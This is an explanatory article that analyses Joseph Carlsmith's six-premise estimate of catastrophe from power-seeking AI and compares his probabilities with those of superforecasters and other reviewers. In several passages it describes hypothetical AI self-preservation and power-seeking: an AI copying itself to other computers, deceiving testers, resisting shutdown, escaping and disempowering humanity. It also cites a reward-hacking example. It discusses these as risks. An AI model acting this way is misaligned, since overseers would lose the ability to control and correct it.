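# How much each premise drives published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

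## The six premises, their probabilities and how to weigh them

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are numerical judgements of how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill humanity or permanently take power away from it. Some people give a single number. Others split the path to disaster into steps, judge how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Estimates of the second kind are easier to argue about, because two people with very different totals may agree on most steps and can see which ones they disagree on.

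The best documented estimate of this kind comes from a long report on power-seeking AI that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released in April 2021, while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. The report's argument has six premises, and his probabilities for them multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The estimate is useful for studying disagreement because other people have assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. About a dozen reviewers did so, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares his figures with those of superforecasters (forecasters with an accurate record on short-range questions) whom the company Good Judgment had recruited.

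### Why the numbers multiply

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a dock strike next month has a 50% chance, and a strike, if it came, would have an 80% chance of closing the port. The chance of a strike that closes the port is then 80% of 50%, or 40%. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

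The rule carries on for as many claims as one likes, provided each new probability assumes all the claims before it. For six premises:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Each premise's probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't treat the premises as independent, though people sometimes object that it does. Someone who thinks that premise 2 makes premise 3 more likely will give premise 3 a higher probability. The estimates can still go wrong, because it is hard to imagine a world where the first four premises have already come true and then judge how likely the fifth is. Carlsmith also warned that people may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Some critics think this biases every many-step estimate downward.

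Conditional probabilities are also easy to mistake for forecasts. Carlsmith's 40% for humanity losing power assumes that all the earlier premises are true. His overall probability of that loss, in the same argument, is 5.4%.

### APS systems and PS-misalignment

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, plan agentically and are strategically aware. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A system is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or stopped the people who want to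 switch it off.

This definition excludes many systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify on that basis alone, because it has not used the plan to choose its own actions. However, an APS system does not have to be superintelligent, or even match humans in every area. One dangerous set of skills is enough, and many smaller systems working together can count as a single APS system.

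PS stands for power-seeking. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. A misaligned program is more like an employee who steals from the company. Much misalignment would be survivable. For example, a controller that sends electricity to one town and neglects another in certain storms does harm, but it isn't trying to gain or keep power, and people can fix it. Carlsmith worries about systems that do seek power, for instance by copying themselves to other computers or misleading the people who test them. He expects this from capable planners with faulty objectives because power helps with almost any objective, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. He treats the hypothesis as an empirical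 claim that could be false, and thinks it is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

A system is fully PS-aligned if no physically possible input would make it seek power in ways its designers did not intend, where an input is information received through the system's intended channels. It is practically PS-aligned if none of the inputs it will actually receive would do so. A system with a tendency to seek power in these ways that its actual inputs never trigger is practically but not fully PS-aligned. In the premises, "PS-misaligned" means not practically PS-aligned.

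### The premises and Carlsmith's reasons

The first premise, timelines, is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave it 65%. He offers little argument for this figure in his report, basing it on his own reading of the trend in AI and on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy. That work includes a model by Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It produced a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by the same year. Expert surveys helped less, because the median probability that machines would be able to take over all human work by the 2060s ranged from 3% to above 50% depending on how the surveyors framed the question.

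Carlsmith also cited the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for a first general AI was 2038 in April 2021. By September 2023 it was 2027, according to *Summary*, a digest of a later, shorter version of his argument. Someone reasoning from the same kinds of evidence in 2023 would probably have given a probability above 65%.

Carlsmith put 80% on the second premise, that people able to build such systems will also have strong incentives to do so. His main reason is that the systems would be useful. Running a company or a programme of experiments means choosing actions by their likely consequences in a complicated world, and systems that can't do that would leave much of the most valuable work undone. He also gave some weight to the chance that training a general planner will be the cheapest way to automate many jobs, and to the chance that planning will emerge in systems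 that developers train for something else. In his usage, there can be incentives to build planners because they are the cheapest option, even if nobody wants the planning itself. Likewise, if the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, whatever buyers would prefer.

The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised programs that don't add up to an APS system will do the work instead. Carlsmith was wary of inferring how a machine must do a task from how people do it, and noted that such inferences have a poor record.

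The third premise, alignment difficulty, is that building APS systems that are practically PS-aligned will be much harder than building ones that are PS-misaligned but at least superficially attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave it 40%. The argument for it starts from how developers now make AI systems. They use training to search for a system that scores well on some measure, without directly choosing its objectives or understanding in detail how it works. The measure may be a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, a program rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure, the system may end up with some other objective that merely went along with high scores in training, much as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who use birth control. And unlike a bridge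 or an aeroplane, a strategically aware system with bad objectives has a reason to look well behaved when tested.

For these reasons, Carlsmith thought full PS-alignment would be very difficult. He gave the premise only 40% because it concerns practical PS-alignment. Developers can limit what a system is able to do and where they use it, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Deception, the most familiar way a dangerous system could look safe, requires rather specific conditions: the system must care about the longer term, benefit from being deployed, and get past testers who are looking for deception. He added that fifty years is a long time to make progress.

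Carlsmith's estimate of alignment difficulty depends on whether he assumes strong incentives. He puts it at 40% given both timelines and strong incentives. In an appendix to the report, he drops the incentives premise and puts it at 35% given timelines alone, because a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. With his 80% probability of strong incentives, these estimates imply about 15% for worlds without them, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

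The first three premises are timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. The later premises assume that these hold, so that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find dangerous ones much easier to make than safe ones. The fourth premise, high-impact failures, is that some deployed systems will then seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. For scale, Carlsmith cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident.

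Carlsmith's figure here is 65%, mainly because so many people would be making decisions. A system that has shown it can design vaccines or win wars is hard to leave unused. The profit from using it goes to the user while most of the risk falls on everyone else, and a careful developer who holds back may lose ground to a careless one. Only some of the people deciding would need to gamble. Carlsmith was pessimistic about countries agreeing to restrain one another, and pointed to climate change, which kept getting worse after a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The remaining 35% comes largely from warning shots, the smaller and earlier failures that he expects people to see and at least partly learn from. He also acknowledged that the systems might be too limited to do damage on this scale, and that companies and governments have every reason to prevent a trillion-dollar mistake.

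Disempowerment, the fifth premise, is that the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave it 40%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. After a disaster of that size, people would recall products and pass laws, and they could use other AI systems against the systems responsible. A power-seeking system would still need money, computers, and either automated factories or human helpers, and would have to get them from people trying to stop it. The figure is as high as 40% because it assumes a trillion-dollar failure has already happened. A world that let that happen has already mishandled its warnings and still lacks an easy way to make the systems safe. The premise would hold even if power were split among many rival AI systems, as long as humans had none, just as chimpanzees have no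 power in a world that no single human rules.

The last premise, catastrophe, is that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and so might a future in which people survive with no say in what happens. Carlsmith gave this premise 95% but admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. The premise could be false if the AI systems made something good of the future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want similar things, or because the systems would be conscious and lead happy lives. Carlsmith did not rule this out, but he saw no strong reason to expect minds to converge on good aims simply because those aims are right. He also stressed that the premise concerns a loss of power that nobody chose. He thought that sharing the world with AI systems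 may turn out to be right if people decide on it knowingly.

To see how the six probabilities combine, a reader can imagine 1,000 possible futures and remove those in which any premise fails.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure, given all earlier premises | Futures remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 650 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 520 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 208 |
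| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 135 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 54 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's published percentages gives a 20.8% chance that the early premises all hold, which would mean a world where the dangerous systems are the easy ones to build. Given the early premises, the late ones have a 24.7% chance (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) of all holding, so that this world ends in catastrophe. In the appendix, he estimated the late premises as a single step and put it at 20%. That shorter version multiplies to 4.6%, a little under the full argument's 5.1%, although it assumes less and so should come out at least as high. The discrepancy is small, and Carlsmith wrote that small differences are in the noise.

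### How firmly Carlsmith held the numbers

Carlsmith's estimates were not very stable. When he put low-end and high-end figures on the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He had two broader doubts as well. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and predictions of that type tend to fail. And the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were in that circle largely because the risk worried them.

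The 5% is also a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 even if some of the six premises were false. A system might escape before anyone chose to deploy it, a laboratory might build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't fully qualify as APS might do the damage. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, also described the figure as a lower bound. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for such routes. An estimator can therefore have two totals. The product total is the result of multiplying the six probabilities, here 5.1%, and the stated total is the overall probability the person gives directly, here perhaps 6% or 7%. Neither includes disasters in which AI obeys the wrong people, which Carlsmith's report doesn't cover.

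The number of premises depends on how the argument is divided. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* uses five core claims, one of which combines disempowerment and catastrophe. Critics hold that using more premises lowers the overall probability. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions must all hold for it to be true.

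In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to above 10%, but he did not update the 2021 probabilities of the six premises. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023) he announced a condensed version for the book *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). *Summary*, a digest of that version, gives a probability above 10% but no number for any single premise. When Carlsmith compared his estimates with those of superforecasters in October 2023, he used the original six probabilities and said that the superforecasters' lower numbers had moved him somewhat, though not heavily. *AI Probability Trees*, an interactive diagram of the argument, lists the same six and notes that he "no longer fully endorses these". Any analysis by premise therefore has to use the 2021 values, even though Carlsmith came to think the total they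 produce is too low.

### Setting one premise to 100%

Which premise holds Carlsmith's total down the most? A simple test is to set one premise to 100%, leave the other five alone and read off the new total. Because the total is a product, this amounts to dividing it by the premise's old value:

new total = old total ÷ old probability of the premise

Setting the alignment difficulty premise to 100% raises Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1% to 12.8%. Setting disempowerment to 100% instead has the same effect, since both premises are at 40%. Timelines and high-impact failures are at 65% each, and setting either one to 100% gives 7.9%. Doing this for incentives gives 6.4%, and for catastrophe, which is already at 95%, it gives 5.4%. These new totals are calculated from the six figures in Carlsmith's report and don't appear in the report itself.

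The test measures how much the total could rise if a premise were certain, so the premise with the lowest probability always has the largest effect. It doesn't measure falls, for which the six premises are equal, since halving any one halves the total and setting any one to zero makes the total zero. Each probability is also conditional on the earlier premises. Setting disempowerment to 100% therefore means that a trillion-dollar failure, in the world the earlier premises describe, would be certain to end in humanity losing power. News that humanity had actually lost power to misaligned AI would be different, because it would also settle most of the earlier premises.

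The same test works for groups of premises. Setting the first three to 100% gives a total of 24.7%, and setting the last three to 100% gives 20.8%. Carlsmith's doubts were therefore spread almost evenly over the two halves of the argument. This matters for later comparisons because an estimator can accept the entire first half without assigning a high probability to catastrophe.

The test also narrows the possible explanations for the revision of May 2022. To pass 10%, the product total has to nearly double. Raising either of the 40% premises to about 78% would be enough, but no other single premise could do it. Raising both timelines and incentives to 100% would bring the total to 9.9%, and adding one percentage point for routes outside the argument would put it above 10%. The new total could therefore be explained by Carlsmith becoming much more pessimistic about alignment, becoming nearly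 certain that APS systems were coming and that people would want them, or moving a little on every premise.

### Splitting a disagreement into log contributions

To compare two people, one needs to know how much of the gap between their totals comes from each premise. Subtracting percentages won't do it, because the premises multiply. Ten percentage points make little difference between 90% and 80%, and a great deal between 11% and 1%. Ratios work better. If one person's total is ten times another's, that factor of ten is exactly the product of the ratios between their numbers on each premise, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write a1 to a6 for the first person's probabilities, b1 to b6 for the second's, and A and B for their product totals. Then:

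ln(A ÷ B) = ln(a1 ÷ b1) + ln(a2 ÷ b2) + … + ln(a6 ÷ b6)

Each term on the right is the log contribution of one premise. Dividing it by the left-hand side gives that premise's share of the disagreement, and the shares add up to 100%. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the shares.

In a hypothetical argument with only two premises, Anna gives them 80% and 50%, for a total of 40%. Ben gives them 40% and 10%, for a total of 4%. Anna's first number is twice Ben's and her second is five times his. The logs of these ratios are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 5 = 1.61, which add up to ln 10 = 2.30, so the first premise accounts for 30% of the gap and the second for 70%. Subtraction would suggest that the two matter equally, because Anna and Ben are 40 percentage points apart on both.

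A premise's contribution to the gap between two estimates can be negative. Suppose Anna had said 45% and 40%, for a total of 18%, and Ben 90% and 2%, for a total of 1.8%. Ben's total is a tenth of Anna's even though he gave the first premise a higher probability, so the first premise contributes −30% of the gap and the second 130%. Real estimates show this too, since the superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith on all three early premises but a lower total.

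The measure has three weaknesses. It fails if anyone answers zero. It is also very sensitive to small probabilities: a step from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a step from 100% to 10%, although few people can tell 1% from 0.1% when judging a future like this one. Finally, it explains only totals calculated by multiplying the premises, not totals that people state directly. The superforecasters' median stated total was 1%, but, as Carlsmith pointed out, their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. Dividing that 0.2% among the premises doesn't explain why the stated total was higher.

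A premise can strongly affect each person's total without explaining any of the difference between two people's totals. This is because the 100% test depends on how far a probability is from certainty, while the log contribution depends on how far it is from the other person's probability. Suppose an estimator copies Carlsmith's figures but gives disempowerment 4% instead of 40%, which makes her total 0.5%, a tenth of his. Raising alignment difficulty to 100% would multiply either total by 2.5. But its log contribution to the gap between them is zero because they give it the same probability, and disempowerment accounts for the whole difference.

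A premise that has little effect in the 100% test can still account for a large difference between estimates. Setting the catastrophe premise to 100% barely changes Carlsmith's total, because he was already nearly sure of it. The superforecasters' median for the same premise was 40%, and that difference alone would put their total below his by a factor of 2.4.

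## Low estimates that grant misalignment: the superforecasters

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument put the overall chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, against his 5%, even though they gave higher probabilities than he did to all three early premises. Their low estimate therefore doesn't come from doubt that powerful AI is coming or an expectation that it will be easy to align, which are the reasons people often assume.

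### Two rounds of forecasting

Superforecasters have built their records mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey project that also uses them, some qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment chose others for their highly accurate records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the study in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over and funded the study through a $231,000 contract.

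In September 2022, 21 superforecasters individually worked through the premises. Good Judgment listed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Their survey closely followed Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which Carlsmith's other reviewers had filled in. In that questionnaire, reviewers give rough probabilities and "a loose sense" of what they think of each claim. The superforecasters' survey added a question about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave them a different overall probability from the one they would have given directly.

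Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added their judgements. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to a different study, gives a reason to prefer these final medians. It argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the trials are relevant evidence. But the individual answers that Carlsmith published all come from the first round, so readers can see how each person's numbers fit together only for that round.

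### Where the gap comes from

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 (median) | Superforecasters, final round, May 2023 (median) | Log contribution to the gap between Carlsmith and the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −0.21 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −0.12 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −0.37 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | +0.96 |
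| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | +2.08 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | +0.86 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | +3.20 |

The log contributions come from the published medians. Carlsmith's product total is about 25 times that of the final round, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.20. Disempowerment contributes 2.08, or 65% of this log gap, high-impact failures contribute 30%, and catastrophe contributes 27%. These late premises add up to more than 100% because the early ones narrow the gap by 22%.

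Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance of a major AI disaster, but their estimates of disempowerment differ about tenfold. Carlsmith's premises multiply to a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which would be a bigger disaster than Chernobyl. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 10%. Including the next premise, disempowerment, lowers Carlsmith's figure to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%.

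The superforecasters give the early premises a 42% chance of all being true, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so their lower total comes from the late premises. Carlsmith's total would rise to about 10% if he adopted their early numbers, but fall to about 0.1% if he adopted their late ones instead. Arguing about timelines or alignment techniques therefore won't bring the two sides together, because those questions concern the early premises.

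Disempowerment accounts for the largest share of the gap between the product totals in both rounds. With the September 2022 medians, the gap is much smaller, a factor of about six, but disempowerment still accounts for 62% of it. Between the rounds, the medians rose on every early premise and fell on every late one. Discussion, the arrival of new forecasters, or both may have caused this.

### The 21 forecasters individually

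Most individual superforecasters share the pattern seen in the medians, at least on the late premises. Carlsmith's late premises multiply to 24.7%, and all 21 superforecasters were below that, with AI Expert 3 the highest at 20.6%. On the early premises, the 20 who answered all three split evenly, with ten above Carlsmith's product of 20.8% and ten below.

For disempowerment alone, 18 of the 21 gave estimates below his 40%, and seven of these gave 1% or less. Only AI Experts 3 and 6 gave higher estimates, at 70% and 50%.

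The forecasters who were surest of misalignment disagreed most about its consequences. AI Expert 8 and Non-expert 6 both put alignment difficulty at 100%. Non-expert 6 also put high-impact failures at 100% and stated a total of 12%. AI Expert 8 put high-impact failures at 0.001% and stated a total of 0.000002%. It's hard to see what grounds anyone could have for a figure that small, especially on a form that asks for rough estimates. Still, the answers show that someone can be certain that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones and also think that dangerous ones will almost never do serious harm.

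The forecasters listed as AI experts were more worried than the others about alignment (a median of 65% against 40%) but less worried about high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%). The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just ten people in one group and eleven in the other, and their answers varied widely. Still, it counts against the idea that the low estimates for high-impact failures came from the forecasters who knew least about AI.

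### Why a failure might stay contained

A forecaster who gives disempowerment a 5% chance even after a trillion-dollar failure thinks humanity would keep control 19 times out of 20. Superforecasters gave reasons for that kind of confidence in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people in 2022 about threats to humanity. One was that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them. This is a good argument against extinction but a weaker one against disempowerment, because people in remote places could survive in a world where humans no longer decide anything important.

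Another common argument starts from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. New technologies have caused accidents and wars, but none has ended human control of the world. People who worry more about AI reply that this is the wrong comparison, because an AI more capable than humans would be more like the arrival of a new and cleverer species. Base rates can't show which comparison is right. A 5% chance of disempowerment looks high to a forecaster who compares AI to past technologies and very low to one who compares it to a cleverer species.

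One superforecaster in the tournament also reported that many others saw recent progress in AI as a repeat of earlier waves of excitement that had ended in disappointment. This skepticism is compatible with the 80% that Good Judgment's forecasters gave to timelines, because an APS system needs only one dangerous set of skills. A forecaster might think such systems very likely by 2070 but far too limited to defeat every government on Earth. Doubts about how capable AI will become would then lower the forecaster's estimates for the late premises, not the early ones.

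The deadline may also matter, because every premise has to come true by 2070. If the first APS systems appear in 2065, they would have only five years to be deployed, fail on a huge scale and take over. In supplementary questions, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. AGI and APS systems are different thresholds, but forecasters who expected AGI that late probably expected many of the dangerous systems to arrive late too. Some of their optimism about the later premises could therefore reflect an expectation that the failures or takeover would come after 2070.

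That part of their reasoning is now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports on a panel that answers the same questions repeatedly. Between the first wave and the eighth, the most common view among superforecasters shifted from AI being the technology of the decade to AI being the technology of the century. The panel also forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, more than twenty years before Carlsmith's deadline. Forecasters who gave low numbers in 2023 because they thought there was too little time before the deadline should now give higher ones, but those who expected people to recover control after a disaster have no such reason to raise theirs.

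Some of the spread may come from the wording. Good Judgment's AI Expert 10 gave two complete sets of answers because the term "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. "Disempowerment" is harder to pin down. One of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, answering the Open Philanthropy form, called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject but was still unsure which outcomes would count. Killing or imprisoning everyone obviously would, but the reviewer could not tell whether a world run by software copies of human minds would. Carlsmith replied that he also had in mind futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends. A forecaster who pictured only killing and imprisonment would have been estimating something narrower than Carlsmith intended, and would naturally have given a lower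 probability.

### Whether the totals are consistent

The final round's stated total of 1% is about five times the product of its medians. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster multiplied correctly. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises. Anna gives the premises probabilities of 80% and 20%, Ben gives them 20% and 80%, and Chloe gives them 30% and 30%. Their totals are 16%, 16% and 9%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each premise is 30%, and the product of those medians is 9%.

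In the first round, the effect ran the other way. The medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, but for the 20 forecasters who answered every question, the median of their own products is about 0.14%. The mean of those 20 products is about 1.5%, because two people, AI Expert 3 and Non-expert 6, account for four-fifths of the sum. The superforecasters' estimate can therefore range from about 0.14% to 1.5%, depending on how one combines the same set of answers.

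Some individuals did give totals that don't follow from their premises. Thirteen of the 21 stated a total that matches their own product or comes very close. AI Expert 9 did not:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0041, or about 0.4%

The stated total was 15%, about 37 times higher. AI Expert 4's mismatch is larger, with a stated total of 5% and premises that multiply to about 0.007%. Both forecasters' stated totals exactly match their figures for disempowerment. That could be a coincidence, or they may have answered the last question as if the earlier premises had already come true. Non-expert 10 gave a total of "20% or around 0%" and also gave 20% for the catastrophe premise.

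These mismatches change which forecasters count as more pessimistic than Carlsmith. There were two by product total and three by stated total, with AI Expert 9 the most pessimistic by stated total. The mismatches also show that the method is hard to use even for people who work with probabilities all the time.

In the supplementary questions, the forecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will lead by 2200 to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Combined with their 40% chance of AGI by 2070, this implies a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe from AGI built by that date. That is more than twice their stated total for Carlsmith's argument and over ten times the product of their medians.

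The questions differ enough for all of these numbers to be defensible. The supplementary question allows 130 more years and covers routes to disaster outside the six premises. AGI may also be a higher bar than an APS system. If so, its arrival would imply a higher risk. Carlsmith pointed out that the different thresholds make 40% for AGI compatible with 80% for APS systems, though he wondered whether they justify so large a gap. Still, a reader who knows only the 0.2% will underestimate how worried these forecasters were, because they gave a risk that many people would call alarming when asked in a single step about a longer period.

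### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, for several reasons. The written reviews he had engaged with hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust the forecasters' numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry about AI less than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise because he sees it as largely an ethical question. The forecasters' individual answers on that premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

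He also made a good case against his own position. Two people can weigh the same considerations differently. Successful forecasters may be best at this weighing, but it is the part of their reasoning that a written review shows least. So a reader who finds the reviews unconvincing might still be wrong to ignore the forecasters' estimates.

Carlsmith also argued that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, consistency requires that lower ones reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on what he expected. Suppose he starts at 5%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will come in lower than him, and would go up to 9% if they didn't. His estimate after a low result then has to be 4%, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. Carlsmith thought he would have expected lower numbers if asked beforehand, so on this reasoning a small change was appropriate.

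Critics of deferring to superforecasters say that skill at one kind of question doesn't carry over to another, and that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. Quality also varies within the group. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, mentions a tournament in which one team's relative Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was four times better than that of the team designated as top forecasters. No one has a scored record of forecasts made fifty years ahead, and no one would ever score a forecast that wrongly dismissed the end of human control.

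The best direct comparison of superforecasters and subject experts so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. This is evidence against both dismissing the superforecasters as amateurs and preferring them to the experts because of their record. The low estimates are also not independent of one another, since nine of the 11 people recruited as sceptics for the Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* were themselves superforecasters.

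The pattern of disagreement gives the superforecasters some support that their track record can't. If they had failed to follow developments in AI, we would expect their numbers to be low on timelines and alignment difficulty, where technical knowledge matters most. Their numbers there were higher than Carlsmith's. They disagreed with him about what happens after a disaster, which depends on how governments, companies and armies respond, and few AI researchers have special expertise in that. But it also depends on how capable AI systems are by then. If superforecasters underestimate that, as their record on AI tests suggests they might, their experience of how human conflicts turn out would help them much less.

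## Low estimates that doubt or delay misalignment

The philosopher David Wallace, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the overall chance of catastrophe at 2%, close to the superforecasters' 1% but for opposite reasons. He gave only 10% to timelines and 30% to alignment difficulty, but 95% to high-impact failures and 75% to disempowerment. He thought dangerous systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070, but that humanity would probably lose control to them if they did. The superforecasters thought such systems were far more likely to exist, but that humanity was far less likely to lose control to them.

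Three other reviewers with low totals doubted the early premises. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave alignment difficulty 15% and called it the most important point of disagreement. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave the same premise 0.1%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, accepted Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty but gave the timelines premise 25%.

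| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Superforecasters (final medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 50% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 75% | 30% | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
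| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | none given | 75% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the early premises | 20.8% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 8% | 0.015% | 42% |
| Product of the late premises | 24.7% | 71% | 11% | 6.5% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Stated total | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The two rows of products come from multiplying the numbers in each column. Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, so his late product uses 100%.

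### Doubts about timelines

Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely tied to knowing how to build an APS system at all. He also doubted that developers would teach such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, this explains both of his low numbers. The systems will take longer to arrive because builders must first solve a hard problem about motivation, and whoever solves it will already know much of what alignment requires. This could also explain his high numbers for the late premises, which assume that dangerous systems turn out to be easier to build and so that this knowledge has not prevented misalignment.

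Carlsmith took the opposite view because developers already build capable systems without understanding how they work. This still seems true. Even Thorstad (2026), who criticizes the case for AI risk in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that current systems remain difficult to interpret despite recent advances. Wallace could reply that today's systems aren't yet APS systems and that getting there will require understanding how they work. That reply gets weaker each time developers make systems more capable without that understanding.

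Aschenbrenner expected a long wait for a different reason. In his August 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy, he put a much lower probability on APS systems than on human-level AI in general. He thought that strategic awareness requires long-range planning, which would be much harder to achieve than a human-level language model, so he expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI. He thought this order would help with alignment, because people would by then have years of experience and could use simpler systems, such as ones that only answer questions, to help align APS systems.

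Carlsmith agreed that such helpers would be valuable but questioned whether people could build ones that answer honestly and don't develop long-term goals of their own. He also pointed out that he was already forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model.

Aschenbrenner calculated that his total would rise from about 0.5% to about 1.3% if he used Carlsmith's figure for timelines. The rest of the roughly tenfold gap between their totals comes from the last two premises, mainly because Aschenbrenner expected society to correct failures before they became permanent.

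He also agreed with Carlsmith about alignment difficulty less than their shared 40% estimate makes it seem. He said that nearly all of the 40% was for systems that would be "subtly misaligned". He expected developers to solve the basic problems, such as getting a system to do roughly what they want, because an AI that fails at this is useless. The two men therefore gave the same probability to different dangers, and the difference is visible only in their later premises. Carlsmith did not accept that the main possibilities were subtle misalignment and decades of elaborate deception.

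Garfinkel's comments on timelines are mostly about what should count as an APS system. He pointed out that thousands of people, using many separate programs, developed the International Space Station, and he expected advanced AI work to be divided up in a similar way. He was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking could come only from many parts interacting, because keeping humans involved would then be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that this might help, but thought much of the important reasoning would still happen inside the parts.

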